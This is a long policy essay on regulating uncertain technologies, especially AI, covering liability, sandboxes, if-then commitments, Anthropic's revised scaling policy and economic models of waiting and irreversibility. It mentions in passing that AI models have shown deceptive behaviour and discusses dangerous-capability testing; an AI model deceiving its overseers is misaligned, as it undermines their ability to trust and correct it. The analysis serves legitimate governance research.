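Uncertainty about how a technology will cause harm can justify delaying a rule if the harm begins with a small accident. Suppose a technology will do a harm of 40 in one of ten equally likely ways, and a rule against any one of them costs 5. A rule chosen at random prevents an expected harm of only 4, so it is not worth its cost. If the harm begins with an accident that costs 2, the regulator can wait for the accident and then adopt the right rule, for a total cost of 7, which is much less than the expected cost of guessing.

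Now suppose the whole harm of 40 arrives at once, with no small accident first, so waiting is useless. A blunt rule that blocks all ten ways the harm could happen, such as a limit on how widely anyone may use the technology, would be worthwhile at any cost below 40. Not knowing how a harm will happen is therefore a good argument against narrow technical rules, but it is an argument against all early rules only if the first failures are likely to be small.

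### People who never learn what they lost

Officials can usually count the people a technology injures but not those it would have saved. According to a discussion of More's principle on the economics website Econlib (2007), the progress people miss by blocking a change is as much a loss as the harm they see after allowing it. Critics of American drug regulation have made the same point since Congress tightened the law in 1962.

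Driverless cars are a recent example. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance. If its cars have one-fifth as many, a ban would lead to 80 avoidable injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers have in their place. The people hurt in those crashes would blame a driver or bad luck rather than the ban.

However, officials could not have known beforehand how safe the cars would be. Waymo has crash records to compare only because officials let the cars drive, which supports Wildavsky's point about learning from use. Waymo was still regulated, since California, one of its main markets, requires permits to test driverless cars and to offer rides in them. This example therefore favours releasing a technology in stages and measuring the results.

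Victims of a wrongful approval can be invisible too. If a chemical causes a few thousand extra cancers among the millions that would occur anyway, no patient can tell whether it caused theirs. Whether victims know what harmed them depends less on which mistake the regulator made than on how quickly the harm appears and whether it has other common causes. Regulators should count the hidden losses from both kinds of mistake. More's principle requires this, although most of his examples are losses from regulation.

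### Rules that outlive their reasons

Early mistakes matter much more when regulators are slow to remove bad rules, and Thierer argues that they usually are. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that American agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. The survey does not show how many of the rules are obsolete, because a rule that still works needs no update.

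The American ban on supersonic flight over land is better evidence for this view. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States because sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. Officials understood the harm but did not know what engineers might later build. Because they limited speed rather than noise, the ban also covered much quieter supersonic aircraft. It was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it.

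Rules can also protect established companies. A $2 million licence would take 20% of the revenue of a company with $10 million in sales but only 0.02% for one with $10 billion. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, fears that American state laws on AI could have a similar effect, because a company might have to comply with 50 sets of rules at once. An engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) adds, in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, that engineers build products around a rule, and that undoing those design choices can be much harder than repealing the rule.

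Legislators can reduce both problems without giving up early regulation. They can exempt small companies and give rules an expiry date, so that they lapse unless someone renews them. More's trigger for revisiting decisions is a milder version of an expiry date. An expiry date reduces the harm from a mistaken rule, which matters most when the regulator knows least. It cannot help with the design choices that worry prof serious, and a company that benefits from a rule will lobby to renew it.

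### Remedies after the harm

Permissive writers usually want injured people to have a remedy, but they prefer tort law, under which people sue those who hurt them, because a court deals with an injury that has happened and does not have to predict one. Max More praised common law for making liability proportionate to how foreseeable a risk was. The prospect of paying for damage also gives a company a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents, and the company usually knows its product better than regulators do.

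The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, examined who would be liable under English law for unintended harm from AI. It concluded that judges could adapt existing doctrines step by step, by analogy with earlier cases, as the law firm A&O Shearman reports in *AI liability*. If the taskforce is right, an injured person in England can already sue, and Parliament doesn't need to decide in advance what AI might do.

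Liability fails to deter harm when the company cannot pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $1 billion could make $50 million from a product with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $10 million. The company therefore expects to profit from selling the product, although the sale causes an expected net loss of $950 million to society as a whole. This happens even if courts are perfect and every victim sues.

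Asbestos is an example of this problem. Workers who inhaled the fibres often fell ill decades later, and in 1982 the manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy because of their lawsuits. A trust that took over its debts paid most claimants only a small fraction of what it judged their claims to be worth. Short argues that tort law in general has not deterred companies from causing injuries that take years to appear.

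Lawmakers could require companies to buy insurance so that they pay for the risk in advance, but as Knight explained, insurers can't price a risk reliably without a group of similar cases. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that making AI companies pay for harm whether or not they were careless could raise the cost of insurance enough to hurt the people the rule was meant to protect.

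Some harms also cannot be compensated. Paying a dead person's family does not restore the life, and a large enough disaster may leave no working court or no survivors to sue. Repeated exposure to ruin, the danger that worried Taleb and colleagues, is entirely of this kind.

A victim must also find the right defendant and prove that it caused the injury. The lawyer Nate Charles (2026), in *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One*, notes that when one automated system acts on the output of another, the evidence that would link the harm to a company may never have been recorded. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, points out that courts set a standard of care only after someone has been injured, and that the judges and jurors who set it are not experts. They may have to decide whether a company behaved reasonably ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely.

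Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks tort law is the main legal check on frontier AI in the United States for now, but finds it inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse". He wants experts with the power to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports holding companies liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation.

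Wildavsky would have had doubts about some of these liability proposals. In *Searching for Safety* he complained that American courts had moved from asking whether a defendant was careless towards strict liability, which makes even a careful defendant pay. He thought this made tort law work like advance regulation, because doctors ordered needless tests and companies kept products off the market. A permissive regime therefore has to choose between liability too weak to deter dangerous companies and liability that deters them but can also discourage the same experiments that regulation would.

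### Whether uncertainty is itself a reason

In *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, the legal scholar Richard Stewart (2002) rejected strong versions of the precautionary principle. He argued that uncertainty alone does not justify caution, but that regulators should take account of people's aversion to large harms and of the value of learning more before they let a risky activity proceed.

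Both reasons work without any special rule about uncertainty. A country that would find a loss of 80 crippling might sensibly pay 10 to avoid a 10% chance of it, although the expected loss is only 8. It would do so because the harm is so large, even if it knew the odds exactly.

A temporary restriction can be better than immediate approval if it gives a regulator time to learn whether a technology is safe. Suppose a technology would bring a gain of 10 and has a 10% chance of doing a harm of 80, so approving it immediately is worth 2 on average. A study that costs 1 would show in advance whether the harm will happen. A regulator who waits for the study can allow the technology if it is safe and ban it otherwise, which is worth 8 on average after paying for the study.

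If a technology's harms would show up only after years of wide use, a regulator learns nothing by waiting and postpones the technology's benefits. Prof serious makes this point about AI, arguing that uncertainty is used to justify restrictions, which then preserve the uncertainty. He proposes an observatory with access to data and to reports of accidents and near misses, and with a direct route to authorities that could quickly change or restrict a system. This is close to what others call evidence-based AI policy.

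Stewart's position is more persuasive than either default. It explains why two equally uncertain technologies can deserve different treatment, since one may threaten a much larger harm or be much easier to study. But it is harder for regulators to apply, because they have to judge how large a harm could be and how much research could reveal when they may know little about either.

### Resilience without defending the status quo

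In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) borrow Wildavsky's emphasis on resilience but not his general preference for markets over regulators. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which they think will be slowly. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to sweep away every obstacle, and count some of the AI industry's strongest opponents among them. They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

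Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. Enthusiasts say that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptics' point but ask whether drug testing could become faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. They cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case where protecting the status quo has become a goal in itself. But they also say that slowing change can give people valuable time to shape its effects.

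They favour many defences against the risks of AI, including aligning models with human intentions, and call resilience the most neglected. Part of their reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think keeping them out of dangerous hands will not be enough. Unlike Thierer's argument, theirs is compatible with strict rules for the companies that build the models.

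The position depends on society having time to adapt, which it might not have if AI came to automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens argues that AI may be very different from earlier technologies and that work on governance and alignment is urgent. Wildavsky's own test suggests looking at whether failures are small or independent enough for people to recover from them and learn, since resilience depends on this.

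## The view that government should gather evidence and keep its options open

Someone who doubts that uncertainty alone justifies restrictions can still see it as a reason to learn more. On this third view, officials should test and monitor a technology more when they know less about it, and postpone most restrictions until they have learned what to restrict. This differs from leaving the market alone, because governments would spend money and pass some laws now.

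### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for this approach to AI. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and they start from four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI could bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems would be able to do, or how best to govern them.
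3. Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such large military uses.
4. Building the institutions to do so will take years.

A web preview of Winter and Bullock's essay includes a fifth assumption, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. The argument does not need it, since a pessimist would want a competent regulator at least as much as an optimist would.

Winter and Bullock think that supporters of permissionless innovation often tacitly assume AI will stay fairly modest. Hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely, so a comparably powerful technology would need some rules. But Winter and Bullock also distrust detailed rules written early. The American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 tried to anticipate the problems of home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

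Supporters of this view want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare for it. AI companies would report their safety test results to a government agency and explain how they protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Auditors would later check whether companies followed their own safety plans. Governments would also hire more experts and expand their own testing. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

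New whistleblower laws would cover dangers as well as crimes. California already protects employees who report that their company has broken the law, but in a new field a company can do something dangerous that no law forbids. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning.

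They also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster. But the bill's sponsors had probably fixed the threshold to reassure small companies, and an agency that can update a definition quickly can also extend it to companies that expected to be exempt.

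Winter and Bullock say these measures would impose only negligible burdens on companies. Their main example is an American reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. Companies that commented on the rule suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

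The claim is plausible for reporting, but sending the email is the cheapest part. A company must also run the tests it reports on, which costs little extra only if it would have run them anyway. Winter and Bullock accept that audits would cost more than reports and that broad whistleblower rules could help employees take trade secrets.

Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. The essay calls its approach "radical" because it would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation, even on a measure with a 95% chance of being useless. Sunstein's warning about leaving nothing for other dangers also applies.

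People who favour lighter rules also argue for keeping options open. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, says on these grounds that regulators should show restraint and that any AI rules they do adopt should have expiry dates and compulsory reviews. It also wants Congress to override conflicting state laws on how companies design and train models. Winter and Bullock would wait to do this, because Congress passes few laws and might never replace the state laws it had overridden. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The two sides disagree about whether a patchwork of state laws or a gap left by removing them would be harder to undo.

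### When more evidence is worth waiting for

A government that is gathering evidence still has to decide when to stop and act. Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, offers a test in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025). Kaivanto wanted to reconcile precaution with the rival innovation principle, which European industry groups have promoted since 2013. It asks officials to assess fully, and address, how each rule would affect innovation. Some critics regard it as a lobbying device for neutralising precaution.

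The strong forms of the two principles conflict because one treats safety, and the other innovation, as too important to trade for anything else. The weak forms only require officials to count both wrongful bans and wrongful approvals as errors and not to wait for certainty. An official can therefore follow both principles by comparing the expected harm from each error.

Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. Wrongly banning it would lose benefits of 10, and wrongly approving it would do harm of 80. The expected loss from banning is 8 (80% of 10), half the expected loss of 16 (20% of 80) from approving. Without more evidence, the regulator should ban it.

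Now suppose a study can give the technology a danger score. Safe technologies score 0 on average and harmful ones score 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so the two groups overlap a lot. In Kaivanto's model, the regulator should ban anything that scores above about −0.2. This would stop 88% of harmful technologies and 58% of safe ones. It would also reduce the expected loss from 8 to about 6.5, so the study is worth up to about 1.5.

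With a much worse study, in which harmful technologies average only 0.2, the best cutoff falls to about −3.4. Even a safe technology would then pass only about four times in 10,000. The study would almost never change the decision, so the regulator might as well ban the technology immediately.

Kaivanto sorts cases into three bands. Officials should restrict a technology now if it falls in the stop band, where practically no result would clear it, and allow it now if it falls in the go band, where practically no result would condemn it. They should wait and monitor only in the band between, where evidence could change their minds. The table gives the limits of the bands if "practically no result" means a chance below 1% of such a result.

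| Average gap between harmful and safe scores | Stop if the ratio is below | Go if the ratio is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.0013 | 775 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle band narrows as the study gets worse. The technology in the example, with a ratio of 0.5, is in the middle band if the gap is 1 but in the stop band if the gap is 0.2. If its chance of being harmful were only 5%, the ratio would be about 2.4 (9.5 divided by 4), and the worse study would move it into the go band. With weak science, the better choice is therefore to risk whichever error seemed to have the smaller expected loss before the study, which can mean either strict or loose rules.

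Governments should gather more evidence as uncertainty grows only if research can distinguish safe technologies from harmful ones, or could soon do so. Kaivanto adds that people who distrust scientists in effect assume it can't. None of them then takes a middle position, and some demand a ban while others demand no rules at all.

The ratio also depends on which rule officials are considering. Suppose that, for the same technology with the better study, a monitoring rule would cost 0.5 if the technology is safe and would prevent half the harm if it isn't. The expected costs are now 0.4 and 8, a ratio of 0.05, so the regulator should adopt the rule immediately while waiting for evidence about a ban. Winter and Bullock's programme follows this pattern, with cheap measures now and expensive ones later.

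Kaivanto expects interest groups to fight over every number in the ratio. His model is still useful for finding out whether a dispute is about the chance of harm, the size of the losses or the quality of the science.

### What sandboxes can and cannot do

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on a limited scale, usually for about six months, while a regulator watches and may relax some rules. An American financial regulator started a forerunner in 2012, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularized the term with a scheme launched in 2016. By 2024 there were 142 active sandboxes worldwide. Many are for financial products, but in 2024 Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices. The EU's AI Act, as passed that year, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026.

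Kaivanto argues that a sandbox works by keeping a product in the middle band. Limits on scale and time prevent a mistake from causing extreme harm while the regulator and the company learn what the product does. By the end, the regulator may know enough to allow or stop it, or the company may have made it safer.

Limiting the scale has this effect only if it reduces the harm by more than it reduces the benefit. If the possible harm were 10,000 instead of 80, the ratio would fall to 0.004, well inside the stop band. A trial with 1% of the users would have 1% of the benefit, and if it also had 1% of the harm, the ratio would stay at 0.004. But if the harm becomes serious only when many people use the product, the harm in the trial might fall to 1, which would raise the ratio to 0.4. A sandbox could therefore suit a lending product that might destabilise a banking system if every bank used it,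 but not an experiment that could release a dangerous virus from a single laboratory.

For similar reasons, Kaivanto thinks sandboxes do not suit general-purpose AI models, although they can suit particular products built with those models. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so nobody can estimate how bad each of the two errors would be. People can also run some models on their own computers, outside any boundary a regulator sets. A firm cap on scale might still help, because the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo have proved, in a model, that caps are robust even when the regulator does not know what a developer may learn.

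### Review dates and triggers

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that officials plan to revise any rule for an emerging technology. The paper builds on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea that a regulation is a kind of technology, with risks and benefits of its own. Periodic reviews help because people know little about a new technology at first and it keeps changing. Because the technology may also produce extreme outcomes, the paper suggests that officials work through scenarios in advance. Companies may react to a rule by campaigning against it or evading it, and for evasion the paper suggests that officials prepare to cope with harms they fail to prevent.

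Scheduling a review does not ensure that it will be useful. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes that regulators write a plan for learning into each rule so that a later review can check the original assumptions, though the review would not bind them to change anything. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* objects that the AI Act's reviews are too slow, since some parts are reviewed every year and others every four years, and that only the European Commission can act on them. Faster revision also has a drawback, because companies cannot plan around rules that may change at any time.

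A trigger depends on evidence instead of a date. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes such commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer or regulator names a dangerous capability and decides in advance what must happen if a model has it. His example is an AI that could guide a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only if determined users could not get that help from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If the developer could not meet these conditions, it would have to pause.

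People who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment to adopt strict safeguards if testing finds a certain capability. Those who expect the capability soon will expect strict safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive will expect little more than testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish.

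It is hard to tell when a model has the capability. The most informative experiment would have novices try to make a real weapon, which nobody could allow, so most testers use easier tasks, such as answering biology questions. A model that fails these tasks is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. More skilled prompting or extra tools can also help a model do better than it did in the test.

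Karnofsky therefore suggests setting the trigger some way below the dangerous level. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a score of 100, models can gain up to 15 points between tests, and a test can understate a model's ability by up to 10. The trigger should then be no higher than 75. Greater uncertainty about the tests or the pace of progress requires a lower trigger, so the restriction takes effect earlier. Uncertainty makes this rule stricter, even though its supporters want to wait for evidence.

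### Whether anyone would act

A government could collect reports for years and still do nothing. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments and competitors to act. In a review of its own if-then policy, Anthropic (2026) said that governments had acted slowly and that politicians had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth.

Winter and Bullock expect regulation to become politically inevitable once the danger is obvious, and think a government that had prepared would regulate better. Legislators could also write triggers into law, so that a restriction would not depend on the political mood when the evidence arrived. But they would have to agree now on what to restrict, and would lose some of the flexibility the approach is meant to protect.

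Libertarians have the opposite fear, that a regulator with more power and staff will look for reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) admits he cannot promise that it won't, but replies that if the public suddenly demanded regulation, companies might prefer a government that could regulate competently.

Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency authority out of their proposals because governments can abuse their powers. This is prudent, but they also say the classic AI catastrophes would require quick and decisive action by the executive. Under their plan, an agency might therefore learn of an imminent danger and have no legal power to stop it.

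### Triggers that never bind

A company that sets its own trigger for pausing can set it too high to matter, or move it when a model gets close. The article *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that many people in 2020 would have named deceptive behaviour by an AI as a reason to pause, and that models have since shown such behaviour, or something close to it, without a pause. Some companies never promised to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of zero on this point because it had no policy for halting development.

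Anthropic's policy shows both what triggers can achieve and how they fail. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to some of its models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says the policy led it to develop these safeguards. Later models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

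In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, in a revision that Karnofsky himself led. Williams and Freund explain the company's reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A company that paused alone might fall behind less careful rivals. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

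Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They still came to see the new policy more favourably, because it requires regular public reports on risk and because they had doubted the company would ever pause. An earlier clause had already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. But they note that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

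Commitments that companies make to themselves are weak evidence about how triggers would work in law. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, no outside body could object or impose consequences when Anthropic revised its policy in 2025. A regulator could set the threshold, choose the testers and apply the same rule to every company, which would remove much of the fear of falling behind domestic rivals. But test results could still be ambiguous, so the law would have to specify whether a company may continue when nobody can tell if its model has crossed the threshold.

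### Harm that arrives before the evidence

Preparation helps only if there is some warning. Suppose that, after the first clear sign of danger, an unprepared government needs 12 months to put an effective rule in place and a prepared one needs 2. Only the prepared government could prevent harm that would come 6 months after the sign. Both could prevent harm that would come after 24 months, and neither could prevent harm that would come after 1 month.

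Winter and Bullock argue, in reply to people who want stricter rules immediately, that their own measures could realistically pass soon, whereas a ban on advanced AI development could not. That is a good reason for such people to support the measures, but it does not address harm that comes without warning. To guard against such harm, a regulator would have to act before the evidence arrives, as Kaivanto's stop band allows when the possible loss is large enough.

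The case for early restriction is strongest for steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and a government cannot recall every copy. Similarly, Winter and Bullock want companies to secure their weights so that they can still delay a release. But the security standards they propose are voluntary. The government would make them a condition of grants and contracts, so a company that wanted neither could ignore them.

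## What economic models say about waiting, learning and irreversible harm

Nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights after publication. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how the prospect of learning more should affect irreversible decisions like this one. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knew how much people would value it later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government can build later on land it leaves alone now, but it can't restore an old forest. This makes waiting more attractive than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest.

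### What waiting is worth

The same reasoning applies to approving a technology. Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of producing benefits worth 100 and a 30% chance of causing harm worth 150, and that nobody can withdraw it after approval. Approving it now is worth 25 on average (70 minus 45). Waiting a year loses 10% of the value, but scientists find out in the meantime whether the technology is harmful. The regulator then approves it only if it is safe, which is worth 63 on average (90% of 70). Waiting is much better, even though the technology looks beneficial on average and the regulator does not mind risk.

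Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain figures with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often. In this example, that planner would see a sure gain of 25, worth only 22.5 if delayed a year, and would approve the technology immediately. The planner ignores the chance to say no after learning more, which is worth 40.5 (63 minus 22.5). Economists call this the option value, or quasi-option value.

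Option value grows with uncertainty. The technology is worth 25 on average in every row of this table, but the gap between the two possible results widens down the table.

| Result if safe (70%) | Result if harmful (30%) | Approve now | Wait a year and learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| +25 | +25 | 25 | 22.5 |
| +40 | −10 | 25 | 25.2 |
| +70 | −80 | 25 | 44.1 |
| +100 | −150 | 25 | 63 |

This is the clearest economic argument for holding a technology back when its effects are uncertain. It supports only a delay, and it does not rely on fear of the worst case.

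The argument fails if the regulator learns nothing by waiting. The regulator then faces the same gamble a year later, when the gamble is worth 22.5, and should have approved the technology at the start. But even a 7% chance of discovering the truth within the year would make waiting slightly better than approving now.

The argument for waiting also weakens if the regulator can reverse an approval. Suppose the regulator learns the truth soon after the technology goes on sale, and withdrawing it then costs 15, including any harm already done. Approving now is worth 65.5 (70 minus 30% of 15), which beats waiting. If the total cost of withdrawal is more than about 23, waiting is better. A regulator might therefore be able to replace a delay with conditions that make withdrawal cheap, such as a register of every buyer.

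### When future knowledge justifies less caution now

Arrow and Fisher, and Henry, dealt mainly with yes-or-no decisions. But many harms build up with use, as when each tonne of a pollutant adds to what is already in the air. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich studied a good that people consume in two periods, learning something about its toxicity in between. They compared two societies that face the same risk today but whose scientists will learn different amounts. If the society that expects to learn more should consume less now, economics would support a kind of precautionary principle.

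The prospect of better information has two opposite effects on present consumption. The information will help people avoid mistakes, so they can expect to be better off later and have less reason to sacrifice now. But it will also make their future consumption more variable, because they will cut back sharply after bad news and consume freely after good news. This variability leads people who save more when their future is less predictable to consume less now.

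In economics, prudence is the tendency to save more when future income is more uncertain, and risk aversion is the dislike of risk itself. If v is the satisfaction people get from consumption, risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″, where each prime mark stands for one differentiation. Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of better information justifies more prevention now only if prudence is greater than twice risk aversion. The condition is also sufficient if the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes. For larger risks with more than two outcomes, the prospect of better information can justify either more or less prevention, unless v belongs to a particular family of functions.

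Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, meaning that a person's willingness to gamble a given share of her wealth doesn't depend on how rich she is. If her coefficient of relative risk aversion is γ and her wealth is x, her risk aversion is γ/x and her prudence is (γ + 1)/x. Her prudence is more than twice her risk aversion only if γ + 1 is greater than 2γ, which means γ is below 1.

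A person with a coefficient of exactly 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles or halves her wealth. Anyone who would refuse that bet has a higher coefficient and fails the condition. With a coefficient of 2, she would risk at most a third of her wealth for an even chance of doubling her wealth, and with a coefficient of 30, only about 2%. The condition is therefore demanding, but it is possible. Gollier and colleagues report that statistical estimates run from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining why shares have paid so much more than safe bonds takes a coefficient of about 30.

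The result is only about whether people should take more precautions because scientists will soon know more. It does not mean that cautious people should take fewer precautions than reckless ones.

Gollier and colleagues ran a simulation in which each unit consumed later does damage worth either 0.8 or 1.15 units, with even odds. A scientific report will then shift the odds to 70–30 one way or the other. With a coefficient of 0.5, the prospect of this report cuts present consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people can never remove the toxic stock. With a coefficient of 1, the prospect of the report matters only if people can't remove the stock. With a coefficient of 2, it raises present consumption if they can remove the stock and has mixed effects if they can't. Many climate models used a coefficient of 1, which may be why they found that future learning made little difference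 to the best policy.

Prevention can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who observed that a government can't quickly undo its investment in pollution control if it learns that the pollution does little damage. For example, a harm of 50 might have a 30% chance of happening, and equipment bought now for 20 might be the only way to prevent it. If the government can resell the equipment for 15 when it proves unnecessary, the expected cost is 9.5, which is less than the expected harm of 15, so it should buy. If the equipment has no resale value, the cost is 20 and it should not. A ban on research can also be hard to reverse, because scientists who move to other fields may not come back.

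Twelve years later, two members of the team, Gollier and Treich (2012), accepted in *Option Value and Precaution* that irreversibility supports the common view that people should preserve more flexibility when uncertainty is greater. But they thought this advice had "a weak economic basis" because of the other effects. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable, arguing that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, although it fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time.

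The original argument still applies to most approvals of a single product, because the choice is yes or no and the stakes are small compared with a country's total wealth. The prudence condition matters more for something like fossil fuel, where the decision is how much to use and the damage could make everyone poorer.

### When nobody can give a single probability

Gollier and colleagues assumed that decision-makers have a probability for each outcome and revise it as evidence arrives. Claude Henry, who had written about the Paris road, and his coauthor objected in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* (Henry and Henry, 2002) that the principle is meant for cases where science cannot supply such probabilities.

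Suppose the chance of harm in the first example is somewhere between 10% and 50%, rather than exactly 30%. The midpoint is still 30%, but approving the technology now could be worth anything from 75 to −25. An ambiguity-averse regulator who judges each option by its least favourable probability, a kind of maximin applied to probabilities, will wait for the evidence, since waiting is worth at least 45. If no evidence is coming, she will ban the technology, whereas a regulator who trusted the 30% figure would approve it.

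Ambiguity aversion can therefore make rules stricter even when a delay would produce no new information, which option value cannot do. It doesn't always lead to a ban. A regulator who gives some weight to each end of the range would still approve the technology unless she put more than 75% of the weight on the bad end. The evidence doesn't determine the weight, so two regulators who read the same studies could reach different decisions.

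Henry and Henry reached a less conservative conclusion than one might expect. They showed that a "non-precautionary" planner, defined as one who considers only options whose results have definite probabilities, does worse than a planner who considers every option. They admitted that the proof is trivial, because removing options can't help. Their example, which follows with invented figures, is more interesting.

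A country generates its electricity from coal, and scientists agree that there is a 50% chance that the emissions will do damage of 100. Switching to gas would cost 20 and reduce the damage to 60, so on average it would just pay for itself. The country could also spend 4 on research into carbon-free power, which would prevent the remaining damage of 60 if it succeeded. Experts can say only that the chance that the emissions are harmful and the research succeeds is between 10% and 30%. After its cost, adding research to the switch is therefore worth between 2 and 14 on average. The precautionary choice in this case is to fund the research, even though it is unproven and its odds are vague.

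Tallon (2026), in *Discussion of "Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle"*, credits Henry and Henry with defining scientific knowledge separately from what decision-makers want. He suggests further work on how to measure the limits of that knowledge and on consistency over time, which is difficult for ambiguity-averse regulators. If such a regulator revises her whole range of probabilities as evidence comes in, she may plan to approve a technology after a good result and then refuse when she gets one.

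### How fast to adopt a technology that might cause a disaster

Governments often have to decide how widely people may use a technology, as well as whether to allow it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back, and they suffer damage in proportion to the technology's power. Each year without a disaster makes the model's planner more confident that none will happen.

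The planner should let a sector adopt the new technology if the damage it would suffer, as a multiple of its output, is below a threshold L. The formula for the threshold is:

(L − α) / (ρ − gN) = (α − 1/R) / (μλη) − (1/R) / (ρ − gO)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How well the new technology suits each sector | 1 |
| R | Quality of the new technology relative to the old | 1.25 |
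| ρ | Rate at which people discount the future | 0.05 a year |
| gN, gO | Growth rates of the new and old technologies | 0.03 and 0.02 a year |
| μ | Belief that the new technology is the disastrous kind | 5%, 10% or 20% |
| λ | Rate at which the disaster arrives if it is | 0.1 a year |
| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 0.5 |

Suppose the sectors' possible damages are spread evenly from 1 to 3 times output. If the planner believes there is a 10% chance that the technology is disastrous, the first term on the right is 40 (0.2 divided by 0.005) and the second is 26.7. Multiplying the difference, 13.3, by 0.02 gives 0.27, so L is 1.27 and about 13% of sectors should adopt. If the planner puts the chance at 5%, L is 2.07 and about 53% should adopt. At 20%, L is below 1 and no sector should adopt.

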